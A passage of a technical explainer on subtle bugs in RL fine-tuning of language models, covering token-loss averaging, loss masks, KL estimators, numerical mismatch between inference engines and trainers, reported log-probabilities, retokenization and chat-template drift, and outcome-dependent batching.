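When a loss averages over tokens, the software should add up the losses of all tokens in the batch and divide once. With $B$ micro-batches, $n_b$ counted tokens in micro-batch $b$, and a loss of $\ell_t$ for each token, the right formula and a common wrong one are

$$L_{\mathrm{right}}=\frac{\sum_{b}\sum_{t\in b}\ell_t}{\sum_{b}n_b},\qquad L_{\mathrm{wrong}}=\frac1B\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{t\in b}\ell_t$$

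The wrong formula averages the loss within each micro-batch, then averages the results. If one micro-batch has 10 tokens and another has 100, each token should have weight 1/110. Instead, tokens in the short one get 1/20 and those in the long one get 1/200. If the average loss is 2 in the short micro-batch and 1 in the long one, the software reports 1.5 instead of 1.09. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average their own share of a batch.

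*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* found this error in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, three libraries for fine-tuning language models. verl's developers fixed it in November 2025. The other two libraries still had it when the paper came out in April 2026, though its authors had submitted a fix to OpenRLHF. They trace the error to pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so all the $n_b$ are the same and the two formulas agree. Fine-tuning data vary in length, so the error affects almost every step.

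The paper exposed the error by training the same model on the same examples in OpenRLHF and verl. OpenRLHF's loss curve was much more jagged than verl's until the averaging was corrected, but the error was not visible in the size of the gradient.

In RL, the same code can be right or wrong depending on the loss the developer wants. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* writes PPO's loss as an average over all tokens, and GRPO's as an average within each answer followed by an average over answers. Code that computes the loss for each micro-batch and then averages the results leaves GRPO's loss unchanged if every micro-batch holds the same number of answers, but it changes a loss that averages over all tokens. With one answer per micro-batch, that loss becomes GRPO's.

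Suppose one of four rollouts is right and has 100 tokens, the three wrong ones have 10 tokens each, and each rollout is in its own micro-batch. Under the all-token average, the right answer's tokens together carry ten times the weight of all the wrong answers' tokens, after accounting for the size of their advantages. The faulty average gives the two sides equal weight, so the developer trains with GRPO's published loss instead of the one in the configuration file. GRPO gives each token in a long answer less weight, which also weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Verma credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with finding and removing a bias of this kind that makes answers longer.

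Hugging Face documents a related quirk in TRL. In one recipe that averages over all tokens, the average covers each batch but not the larger batch that the trainer accumulates before an update. A developer who picks smaller batches to save memory may therefore unintentionally change the loss.

### A mask that selects the wrong tokens

With a mask $m_t$ of ones and zeros, the average loss over the tokens that count is

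$$L=\frac{\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

If the mask is all zeros, computing the masked average loss divides zero by zero, and the invalid result would at least attract attention. Programmers often prevent that by making the denominator at least 1, which produces a zero gradient instead. An optimizer with momentum, such as Adam, may still change the weights for a while because of earlier gradients.

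A sensible option can produce an empty mask. TRL lets users exclude answers that hit the length limit, a feature of the DAPO recipe. Hugging Face pairs this option with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Someone who copies the option but sets a limit of a few hundred tokens could exclude every answer to a hard problem. The model would then learn only from easier problems, or from nothing if every answer hit the limit.

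Masks can also include too much. Models that use tools receive text mid-answer, such as search results, which the trainer needs as context but should not train on. Suppose the correct rollout, with its advantage of +1.73, consists of 50 tokens that the model wrote and 450 tokens of search results. With the right mask and GRPO's averaging, each of the model's tokens gets 1/50 of the weight. If the mask also includes the search results, each token gets 1/500, and 90% of the weight goes to text that the model didn't write.

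Training on those 450 tokens serves no purpose in a policy gradient, because making them more likely doesn't change what the search engine returns and so can't raise the reward. Training on them could teach the model to invent search results. When the answer is wrong, the update would make the retrieved text less likely, even if the text was accurate and the model misread it. The model still learns from its own tokens, but at a tenth of the intended strength, so its reward may rise slowly.

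The documented mask errors (the missing end-of-text token and the bug in Verma's book) come from supervised fine-tuning. Verma discusses the bug in a part of the book about training a web agent. Printing the tokens that a mask selects would expose most such errors in minutes.

### How large are the measured effects?

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* measured the effect of the averaging error by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and testing it on six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. Fixing the averaging alone raised the mean score from 48.3 to 49.1, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised the score by 5.1 points, to 53.4, and fixing the averaging as well raised it to 54.0, a slightly clearer gain. All these figures are for supervised training. The paper also corrected the averaging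 in the RL code of two other methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, but did not measure the effect of that correction alone.

Researchers have tested the KL errors in RL runs, with mixed results. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with $\beta=0.001$. Runs with the correct gradient and runs with k3 in the loss reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed too close to the reference model for the choice of divergence to matter, which fits the 55% row in the table above. Runs with k1 in the loss, which does not restrain the policy, had the largest KL divergence for a given reward.

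The results were different when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy started far from its reference. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of math problems, using only fresh samples.

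| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Right | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | True gradient minus the swapped one | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Swapped, token by token | Stable |

The collapse of k3 in the reward is expected from the negative numbers in the two-option example, since the penalty can drive the policy away from the reference model. The k1 loss is harder to explain. On average it should behave like no penalty, yet Qwen became unstable at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 1, and Llama at every value tried except 0.1. Noise is the likely cause. With $\beta=1$, the k1 loss would effectively lower the advantages in the four-rollout example from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.73 and −1.58. But noise alone doesn't explain why Llama was stable at 0.1 and unstable at 0.05, so chance may have played a part.

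The configuration with the correct gradient also produced better models, on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training data. This is the best evidence that the choice matters in practice, but Shah and colleagues used $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 1, at least 50 times the 0.001 that Hugging Face quotes for DeepSeek-R1. Several recipes in Hugging Face's index, including those for DAPO and Dr. GRPO, have no KL penalty, so these KL errors can't affect them.

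There is much less evidence about the ratio error in TRL. *Evaluation Blindness* doesn't compare runs with and without the fix, and the number of affected runs is unknown. The documented mask errors all come from supervised training, so they don't show how much reward an RL run loses when its mask is empty or covers a tool's output.

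## Why do the inference engine and the trainer disagree about the same token?

Even a loss function without these errors needs correct log-probabilities. The inference engine and the trainer compute slightly different log-probabilities from the same weights, mainly because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

### Sums that depend on the order

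A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. In a format with three decimal digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 again changes nothing. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240:

$$(1230+4)+4=1230,\qquad 1230+(4+4)=1240$$

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how many different results such errors can produce. It adds eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different sums, even though Python's ordinary numbers keep about 16 digits.

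Language models mostly use much shorter numbers. The usual format is BF16, which has 16 bits. FP16 also has 16 bits but divides them differently.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2 | Gap from 16 to 32 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
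| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 0.125 | 2 | 448 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32, so values rarely overflow or underflow in training. But it has three fewer bits of precision than FP16, which makes its rounding errors eight times as large. Adding 1 to 256 twice in BF16 leaves 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. FP16 gives 258 both ways. Some researchers therefore train in FP16 to reduce the mismatch.

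GPUs usually keep running totals in FP32 and round only the finished sum to BF16, so real errors are smaller than in this example. But the final rounding can enlarge a tiny difference, because two totals on opposite sides of a rounding boundary round to neighbouring BF16 numbers no matter how close they were.

### Why the two programs add in different orders

A kernel is a routine that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. In a language model, normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) all add up long lists of numbers. For speed, a kernel divides this work among many processor cores, and how it divides the work determines the order in which the numbers are added.

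*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives two reasons why the order differs between the programs. First, they use different kernels. Inference engines rely on libraries such as FlashInfer, which specialize in generating text and don't work in a trainer. Second, the engine generates one token at a time and reuses stored results for earlier tokens, while the trainer processes the finished answer all at once.

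Thinking Machines gives an example of how stored results can change a sum. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four. The blocks then contain different tokens, so the partial sums differ too.

The other reason is the batch size, the number of texts that the program processes together. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole list. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums. The same kernel can therefore give different results for the same text when the batch size changes.

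In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The two calculations are mathematically identical, but the largest difference between their results for that row was about 1,669. This example exaggerates the problem, because each number in the result is the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million in size that largely cancel out.

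During RL, the inference engine's batch size keeps changing as short answers finish and long ones continue. The engine can therefore give the same token different probabilities at different times, even before the trainer does anything.

According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass, the calculation that leads from the text to the probabilities, normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects, for the forward pass, the popular explanation that the random order in which cores finish is the cause. The *Diagnosing* paper lists such operations among the possible causes, however, so the explanation may apply to some kernels. When debugging, getting identical results from two runs of the same batch doesn't show that the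 engine is consistent across batches.

### What happens when the order is fixed

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each text in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this means using one configuration for all sizes, which made Thinking Machines' version about 20% slower than a standard library. Attention is harder, because if a kernel splits the earlier text into however many pieces will keep all cores busy, the boundaries between pieces can change from batch to batch. Using pieces of a fixed size, say 256 tokens, keeps the boundaries the same.

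To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 distinct answers, even though the engine always chose the most likely token. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order caused the variation, because the new kernels left the weights, the prompt and the mathematics unchanged.

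Generation became slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26, with software that the company had not yet fully optimized.

Batch-invariant kernels stop the engine's results from varying with batch size, but those results can still differ from the trainer's. Thinking Machines also had to change the trainer until both programs produced the same bits. The KL divergence between them then stayed at exactly 0 throughout an RL run. In a run with the usual kernels and a correction for the mismatch, it was about 0.001, with occasional spikes. The *Diagnosing* paper also achieved an exact match by running the same model code and kernels in both programs and fixing the order of addition.

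The inference engine and the trainer disagree because they perform different calculations, and the number format affects how large the disagreement becomes. Low precision alone would not cause a mismatch, because two programs that perform the same BF16 operations in the same order make the same rounding errors and get the same result.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch also depends strongly on the model's current weights and that smaller updates can suppress the mismatch, so it argues against treating it as fixed rounding noise. This is compatible with the experiments above, because rounding error can itself depend on the weights. For instance, the weights determine how large the intermediate numbers are, and the gaps between BF16 numbers double at every power of two.

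### The last layer and quantized weights

The model's last layer computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials to get probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one score multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor, so rounding errors in the scores directly change the probabilities.

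Suppose the engine computes a raw score of 20.06 for a token and the trainer computes 20.07. BF16 numbers in this range are 0.125 apart, so the scores round to 20 and 20.125. If the token has a probability of 50% in the engine and all other scores agree, it gets 53% in the trainer. With FP32 in the last layer, the difference would stay at 0.01 and the probability would change by only a quarter of a percentage point. However, higher precision in the last layer can't undo differences that have built up in earlier layers.

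Quantization also causes disagreement, because developers often store the engine's weights in 8 or fewer bits to generate text faster, while the trainer keeps more precise ones. In FP8, a weight of 1.05 is rounded to 1, whereas BF16 stores it as about 1.047. Real software rescales groups of weights before rounding them, but the rounded weights still have very few digits. The engine therefore samples from a slightly different model than the trainer's, and fixing the order of addition can't remove that difference.

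### How far apart are the probabilities?

The *Diagnosing* paper compares the inference engine and the trainer, both with BF16 weights, on a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to a competition problem. The sentence begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The log-probabilities were almost the same at most positions. After "The problem states", however, the engine assigned the highest probability to "that", while the trainer assigned it to a colon followed by a line break.

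The trainer gave the colon a log-probability of −0.577, or 56%, which leaves at most 44% for "that". The colon's raw score in the trainer was therefore at least about 0.25 higher than the score for "that". In the engine, "that" scored at least as high as the colon, so the gap between the two scores differed by at least about 0.25 between the programs. For scores from 16 to 32, a difference of 0.25 is only two BF16 steps.

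A flipped first choice is easy to notice, but it matters less in RL than the difference in log-probability, which enters the update. The engine usually samples at random instead of always taking the likeliest token, and the trainer scores whatever text the engine wrote. In a training run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small in every batch, but the largest differences came close to 1.0 for some tokens. A difference of 1.0 means one program gave the token 2.7 times the probability the other did.

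### Why mixture-of-experts models are worse

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the weights of a layer, and a tiny change in the input usually changes the output only slightly. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each token through the few with the highest scores.

Suppose a router selects the four highest-scoring experts, and the fourth and fifth experts score 0.1002 and 0.1001 in the inference engine. If rounding in the trainer lowers the fourth expert's score by 0.0002, the two swap places, and the trainer uses the fifth expert's output instead of the fourth's. The next layer then receives a noticeably different input, which may cause its router to choose different experts too, and the change passes through all later layers.

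Yu and colleagues measured how often the inference engine and the trainer select different experts in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 24 layers and selects four experts in each. They ran both programs on the same preceding text at 6,000 positions from 250 answers. On average, the programs selected different sets of experts in 3.69 layers per position. They selected the same sets in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions.

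Yu and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the 256 most likely next tokens at each position. They did the same for a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model, same experts in all layers | Mixture-of-experts model, different experts in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.079 | 0.240 | 0.343 |
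| Share of differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Share of differences above 1 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Where the programs selected different experts in seven or more layers, the standard deviation rose to 0.457, and 18.5% of the differences exceeded 0.5. This supports the explanation based on expert selection, but selection at the current token can't explain all of the mismatch, because the differences were three times as large as in the dense model even when the experts were the same in all layers.

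Yu and colleagues suggest that different expert choices at earlier tokens may account for some of the remainder, because attention carries their effects forward. They couldn't test this, because the programs had agreed on every recorded choice in the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. Rounding errors could also explain part of the link between differing experts and differing scores, since larger errors both change more experts and shift the final scores more. Forcing the trainer to use the engine's experts, which developers also do as a remedy, would test more directly whether the choice of experts causes the disagreement. The comparison also doesn't show how much worse the disagreement is in mixture-of-experts models in general, because it covered only one model of each type, and the two differed in size as well as design.

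### The same shift matters more for an unlikely token

Rounding errors change the raw scores, but the loss uses probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability the trainer assigns to the sampled token, and $q$ the probability the engine assigns to it with the same weights. The ratio $k=p/q$ is the factor in the loss that measures the mismatch.

The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Yu and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the difference between the two programs' log-odds:

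$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Taking the exponential and multiplying by $1-p$ gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q}=\frac{p}{q}-p=k-p$$

so that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

This holds for any two probabilities between 0 and 1. It is useful because raising a token's raw score, with all other scores fixed, raises its log-odds by the same amount. If the trainer's score for the token is 0.125 higher and all other scores agree, $\varepsilon$ is 0.125, whether the token is likely or unlikely. The factor $1-p$ then determines how much of the shift reaches the ratio.

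| Trainer's probability $p$ | $k$ if $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $k$ if $\varepsilon=0.3$ | $k$ if $\varepsilon=1$ | $k$ if $\varepsilon=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 2.55 | 0.43 |

With $\varepsilon=1$, a token with 99% probability in the trainer has 97.3% in the engine, so the ratio stays close to 1. A token with 10% probability in the trainer has 3.9% in the engine, so the ratio is 2.55. The mismatch is therefore easiest to see where the model is unsure how to continue, even if the numerical error is no larger there.

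Yu and colleagues measured how the numerical error $\varepsilon$ varies with the model's confidence. They sorted about 12 million tokens from the mixture-of-experts model into 18 groups, from almost certain to a probability of about 32%. The median of $\varepsilon$ stayed within 0.006 of zero in every group. Its typical size, the median absolute deviation, ranged only from 0.157 to 0.288, whereas the typical size of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000.

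They also report a rank correlation of −0.028 between $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of $1-p$. This doesn't rule out much larger shifts for confident tokens, because positive and negative shifts could cancel out. The absolute size of $\varepsilon$ is a better test. Its correlation with the logarithm of $1-p$ was −0.12 among tokens with $p$ up to 0.995, so the shifts were slightly larger for confident tokens. Above that level, the limited precision of the stored log-probabilities dominates $\varepsilon$. In this model, then, the shift hardly depends on confidence, and Yu and colleagues base their correction on that finding. Logs from their training runs, which used a different pair of programs, showed a similar pattern.

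### A few very large disagreements

The averages don't show the most serious cases. The next table shows the size of $\varepsilon$ for about 12 million sampled tokens from each of the two models.

| Size of $\varepsilon$, ignoring its sign | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Exceeded by 1% of tokens | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Exceeded by 0.1% of tokens | 0.69 | 2.04 |
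| Share of tokens above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest value | 2.1 | 19.4 |

A 1,000-token answer from the mixture-of-experts model would contain about 11 tokens with a shift above 1. The dense model would produce one such token in about 3,600. The largest shift in the mixture-of-experts model changed a token's odds by a factor of roughly 260 million.

Yu and colleagues describe the mixture-of-experts model's distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than its usual spread would suggest. For most tokens, though, it looks like the dense model's distribution stretched by a factor of three. In both models, the value that 0.1% of tokens exceed is about seven standard deviations, far higher than in a bell curve. The models differ most clearly within that 0.1%, where the largest shift is 66 standard deviations in the mixture-of-experts model and 21 in the dense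 one.

During RL training of a multimodal model, its developers found individual tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as low as about 0.01 in the trainer. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same answer differed by only about 0.001 on average. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is about −4.2 and $k$ is 0.025, so the engine would generate this token 40 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply.

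The reverse case is rarer in the training data, because the engine seldom samples a token to which it assigns a low probability. When it does, the ratio can be very large. For example, if the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the engine gives it 0.01, $k$ is 40. The identity keeps $k$ between $p$ and 1 when $\varepsilon$ is negative, but sets no upper limit when $\varepsilon$ is positive.

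## When does the trainer score something other than what was sampled?

The trainer could work from a wrong record of what the engine sampled even if both programs did exactly the same arithmetic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists the mismatches that the infrastructure should remove before anyone corrects the loss. Besides numerical differences and outdated weights, the list contains three recording errors: the engine may report a different probability from the one it used, the trainer may receive different tokens, and the batch may omit answers because of how they turned out.

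### The reported probability

An inference engine often changes the model's distribution before it draws a token. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, and a constant below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After top-k or top-p, the engine scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

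Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and top-p is 0.9. A and B together reach 0.9, so the engine discards C. It then draws A with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.667, and B with probability 0.333. If it draws A, the engine could report either 0.6, the model's original probability, or 0.667, the probability with which it actually drew A.

By default, vLLM's current engine, V1, reports a probability of 0.6 because it takes log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties and filters, according to vLLM's user guide. Setting `logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs` gives 0.667 instead. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues found that V1 could not directly return the probabilities it sampled with, so they had to patch it.

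If the engine reports probabilities from before temperature scaling, the trainer can clip tokens before the policy has changed. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. If the trainer applies the same temperature but the engine reports 0.6 for A, the ratio starts at 1.30 instead of 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, A then contributes nothing to the policy gradient when its advantage is positive. This can happen in any system that takes $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ directly from the engine, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does.

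Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) reports that PipelineRL, an asynchronous training system, encountered the wrong log-probability default when it moved to vLLM V1. Early in training, the share of clipped tokens, the KL divergence, the entropy and the reward all departed from those of a reference run. Switching to processed log-probabilities removed the average offset, but the training curves matched only after the developers also fixed the engine's caching and scheduling defaults, the way it loaded new weights, and the precision of its last layer. The case therefore doesn't show how much the wrong log-probabilities alone reduced the reward.

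Top-p can cause an error that no ratio reveals. Suppose A, B and C all lead to equally good answers, each with an advantage of +1. A correct update would then do nothing on average. In practice, each token's raw score moves by its drawn probability minus the trainer's probability, times the ratio and the step size:

| Engine reports for A and B | Trainer's distribution covers | Ratio for A and B | Average push on A, B and C |
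|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | A, B and C | 1 | +0.067, +0.033, −0.100 |
| 0.667 and 0.333 | A, B and C | 0.9 | +0.060, +0.030, −0.090 |
| 0.667 and 0.333 | A and B only | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the measured mismatch is zero, yet the update makes C less likely just because the filter excludes it. With an advantage of −1, the signs reverse and C becomes more likely, even though it was never sampled. These effects don't cancel within an answer. Li and colleagues point out that although a group's advantages average to zero, the expected advantage is positive for text leading to a right answer and negative for text after a mistake.

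Li and colleagues say the fix is to report the distribution the tokens were drawn from. For top-p, this isn't enough if the trainer only reweights the samples, because the ratio of 0.9 shrinks the push by a tenth and can't bring back a token that never appears. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies that work: the trainer can discard the same tokens as the engine, as in the last row, or the developer can switch the filters off. The paper's experiments used a temperature of 1 and no filters, and the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer stayed at around 0.001.

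In 2025, TRL recomputed $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in the trainer instead of using the value the engine reported, according to LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*. This avoids the false ratio of 1.30, but if top-p is on, the case in the first row of the table applies again.

A quick check is to sample a few answers with top-k set to 1. Only one token remains at each step, so its probability of being drawn is 1 and `all(lp == 0 for lp in logprobs)` should be true. Raw log-probabilities would fail this test. A second check compares the engine's log-probabilities with the trainer's at the same weights. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* does this with an error measure where 1.0 is a perfect match, and recommends investigating anything above 1.05. This comparison would miss the case in the first row, where both programs use the unfiltered distribution,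 so the sampling settings need checking too.

An engine upgrade can change the meaning of the log-probabilities it reports without being the cause of a bad run. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer of the training library prime-rl saw lower rewards after upgrading vLLM. The new version had changed the meaning of "processed" log-probabilities to include top-k and top-p. But taking the values right after temperature scaling gave the same poor reward curve, and the cause turned out to be the trainer's code for loading checkpoints.

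### The same text in different tokens

Several token sequences can usually decode to the same string. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an account of the training framework Miles, gives the example of a model that samples "Hel" and then "lo". The two tokens decode to "Hello", but encoding "Hello" gives a single token. If the pipeline passes only text to the trainer, the trainer scores a token that the model never sampled.

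Suppose the model samples "Hel" with a probability of 1% and then "lo" with 90%, but the trainer re-tokenizes the text as the single token "Hello", which had a probability of 60%. The trainer then scores the text at 60% instead of 0.9%. If the answer was right, the update makes "Hello" more likely and gives no direct credit to the two tokens that the model wrote. The engine also recorded two log-probabilities where the trainer has one token, so the two lists no longer line up. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes occasional unexplained spikes in the loss and, eventually, a crash because the lengths differ.

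vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the developers of the training framework Agent Lightning, gives an example of a mismatch that doesn't cause a crash. A model generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". Both versions have two tokens, so every list has the expected length and no error exposes the mismatch. Importance ratios can't repair this, because they would divide the trainer's probability of "HAV" by the inference engine's probability of "H", which is a different token.

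*T1* (2026) defines token drift as the failure of encoding to undo decoding, so you can check for it with `encode(decode(ids)) == ids`. A mismatch shows that a pipeline that passes text would change this answer's token IDs, but it doesn't mean that the model did anything wrong.

The fix is to train on the exact token ids the engine returns, which are the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary, and never to re-encode text decoded from them. The software can still decode the ids to compute a reward or find a tool call, as long as the resulting text never replaces them. Decoding loses information about how the model split the text, but the original ids preserve it. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the ids through its chat interface if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true.

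In a conversation with several turns, the ids must pass both ways between the engine and the trainer. If the trainer keeps "Hel" and "lo" but the engine receives the single token "Hello" at the start of the next turn, the trainer will score everything in that turn after a context the engine was never given. LMSYS therefore requires the prompt and answer of one turn to be an exact prefix of the next turn's prompt. *ProRL Agent* (2026) meets this requirement by keeping the ids of earlier answers and tokenizing only new messages, such as tool output.

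Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and computed two updates from the same answers, one with the original tokens and one with some tokens split in two. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch. The shifts pointed slightly in the same direction across batches, so they would not fully average out over training.

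Real pipelines change far fewer tokens, at least on simple tasks. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded answers from four models, up to 5.2% of the answers changed but at most 0.08% of the tokens. That is less than a thirtieth of the smallest share they tested in the update experiments. They also trained on school mathematics with a tenth of the tokens split. The runs with the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. Retokenization therefore looks like a small, easily avoided error for single answers to math problems. The audit provides little evidence about long conversations with tools, where software also rewrites the text.

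### Templates that rewrite the conversation

A chat template turns a list of messages into one string and marks who is speaking with special tokens, each with its own reserved id. Many interfaces reapply the template to the whole conversation at every turn, and the result may differ from what the model wrote.

Tool calls are a common example. LMSYS describes a case where a model writes a compact call beginning `{"name":"bash"`. The software parses it into a data structure, and at the next turn the template writes `{"name": "bash"`, with a space after the colon. The meaning is the same, but the tokens differ. vLLM notes that some parsers also repair invalid calls. This removes the model's mistake from the training data, so the update can't discourage it.

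Templates can also delete text. By default, the Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent programs send terminal output as a user message, so after each command the template deletes the reasoning behind the model's earlier actions.

Special tokens cause mismatches at the borders between messages. Qwen3 stops after its end-of-turn marker, but its template adds a line break after the marker, so LMSYS adds the missing line break. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling a marker for the speaker it expects next. If a different speaker follows, LMSYS replaces the marker and excludes the replacement from the loss. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes another failure, in which a marker leaks into the decoded text. Encoding that text yields several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one, so the turn stays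 malformed in every later request.

The symptom is a jump in the difference between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities right after a message boundary or a tool call. Rounding errors should not cluster there. Hugging Face provides a direct test, which applies the template to a short dummy conversation with and without a tool's reply and checks that the longer result begins with the shorter one (`with_reply[:len(without_reply)] == without_reply`). Of 19 model families, 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block before the last answer and drops the block once a tool replies. Changing one line of the template fixed it.

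This test covers only tool messages, so an agent program that inserts user messages mid-task needs a similar test for those, whose dummy answer includes some reasoning. After each rollout, LMSYS also compares the stored tokens with a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. It tolerates differences in the model's own text, which are unavoidable, but treats any difference in the markers or in other speakers' text as a bug.

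Storing token ids fixes most of these errors too, because the template then handles only new messages. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* describes a version for servers that receive whole conversations. The server renders the conversation, finds the end of the model's last answer, and replaces all tokens up to that point with the stored ones. Developers who can reach the model only through a message API can't do this. For them, Hugging Face recommends a renderer, which is code written for one model family that converts messages to tokens in a controlled way. Prime Intellect maintains a library of renderers.

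Stored ids don't help when the agent program deliberately rewrites history, for example by replacing dozens of turns with a summary. No single sequence then matches what the engine read at every turn. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and training only on what follows, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. Agent Lightning instead makes each call to the model a separate training sample. This keeps every sampled token with the context the engine used, but takes more computation. LMSYS estimates that a typical programming task has 30 to 50 turns, and that training on one joined sequence takes about a tenth of the computation of training on each call separately.

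### Batches that depend on the outcome

A batch can misrepresent the policy even when every token and probability in it is correct. This happens when the software decides which answers to keep after seeing how they turned out. Li and colleagues give the examples of filtering answers by reward and deferring long answers to a later batch.

In the earlier example of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the correct answer is also the longest. If the trainer starts as soon as three answers are ready, all three have a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from a prompt it solved. Over many prompts, this cutoff removes the data needed to tell whether long answers earn more reward, and reweighting the short answers can't replace it. Deferring the long answer to a later update keeps it in the data, but by then the weights that generated it are out of date, and the rest of its group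 may be missing.

Filtering by reward does less harm than one might expect when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $P$ be the policy's chance of solving a prompt, and use it as the baseline. Right answers then have an advantage of $1-P$ and wrong ones $-P$. Because $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, their average contributions to the gradient are

$$(1-P)\,\nabla P\quad\text{and}\quad -P\,\nabla(1-P)=P\,\nabla P$$

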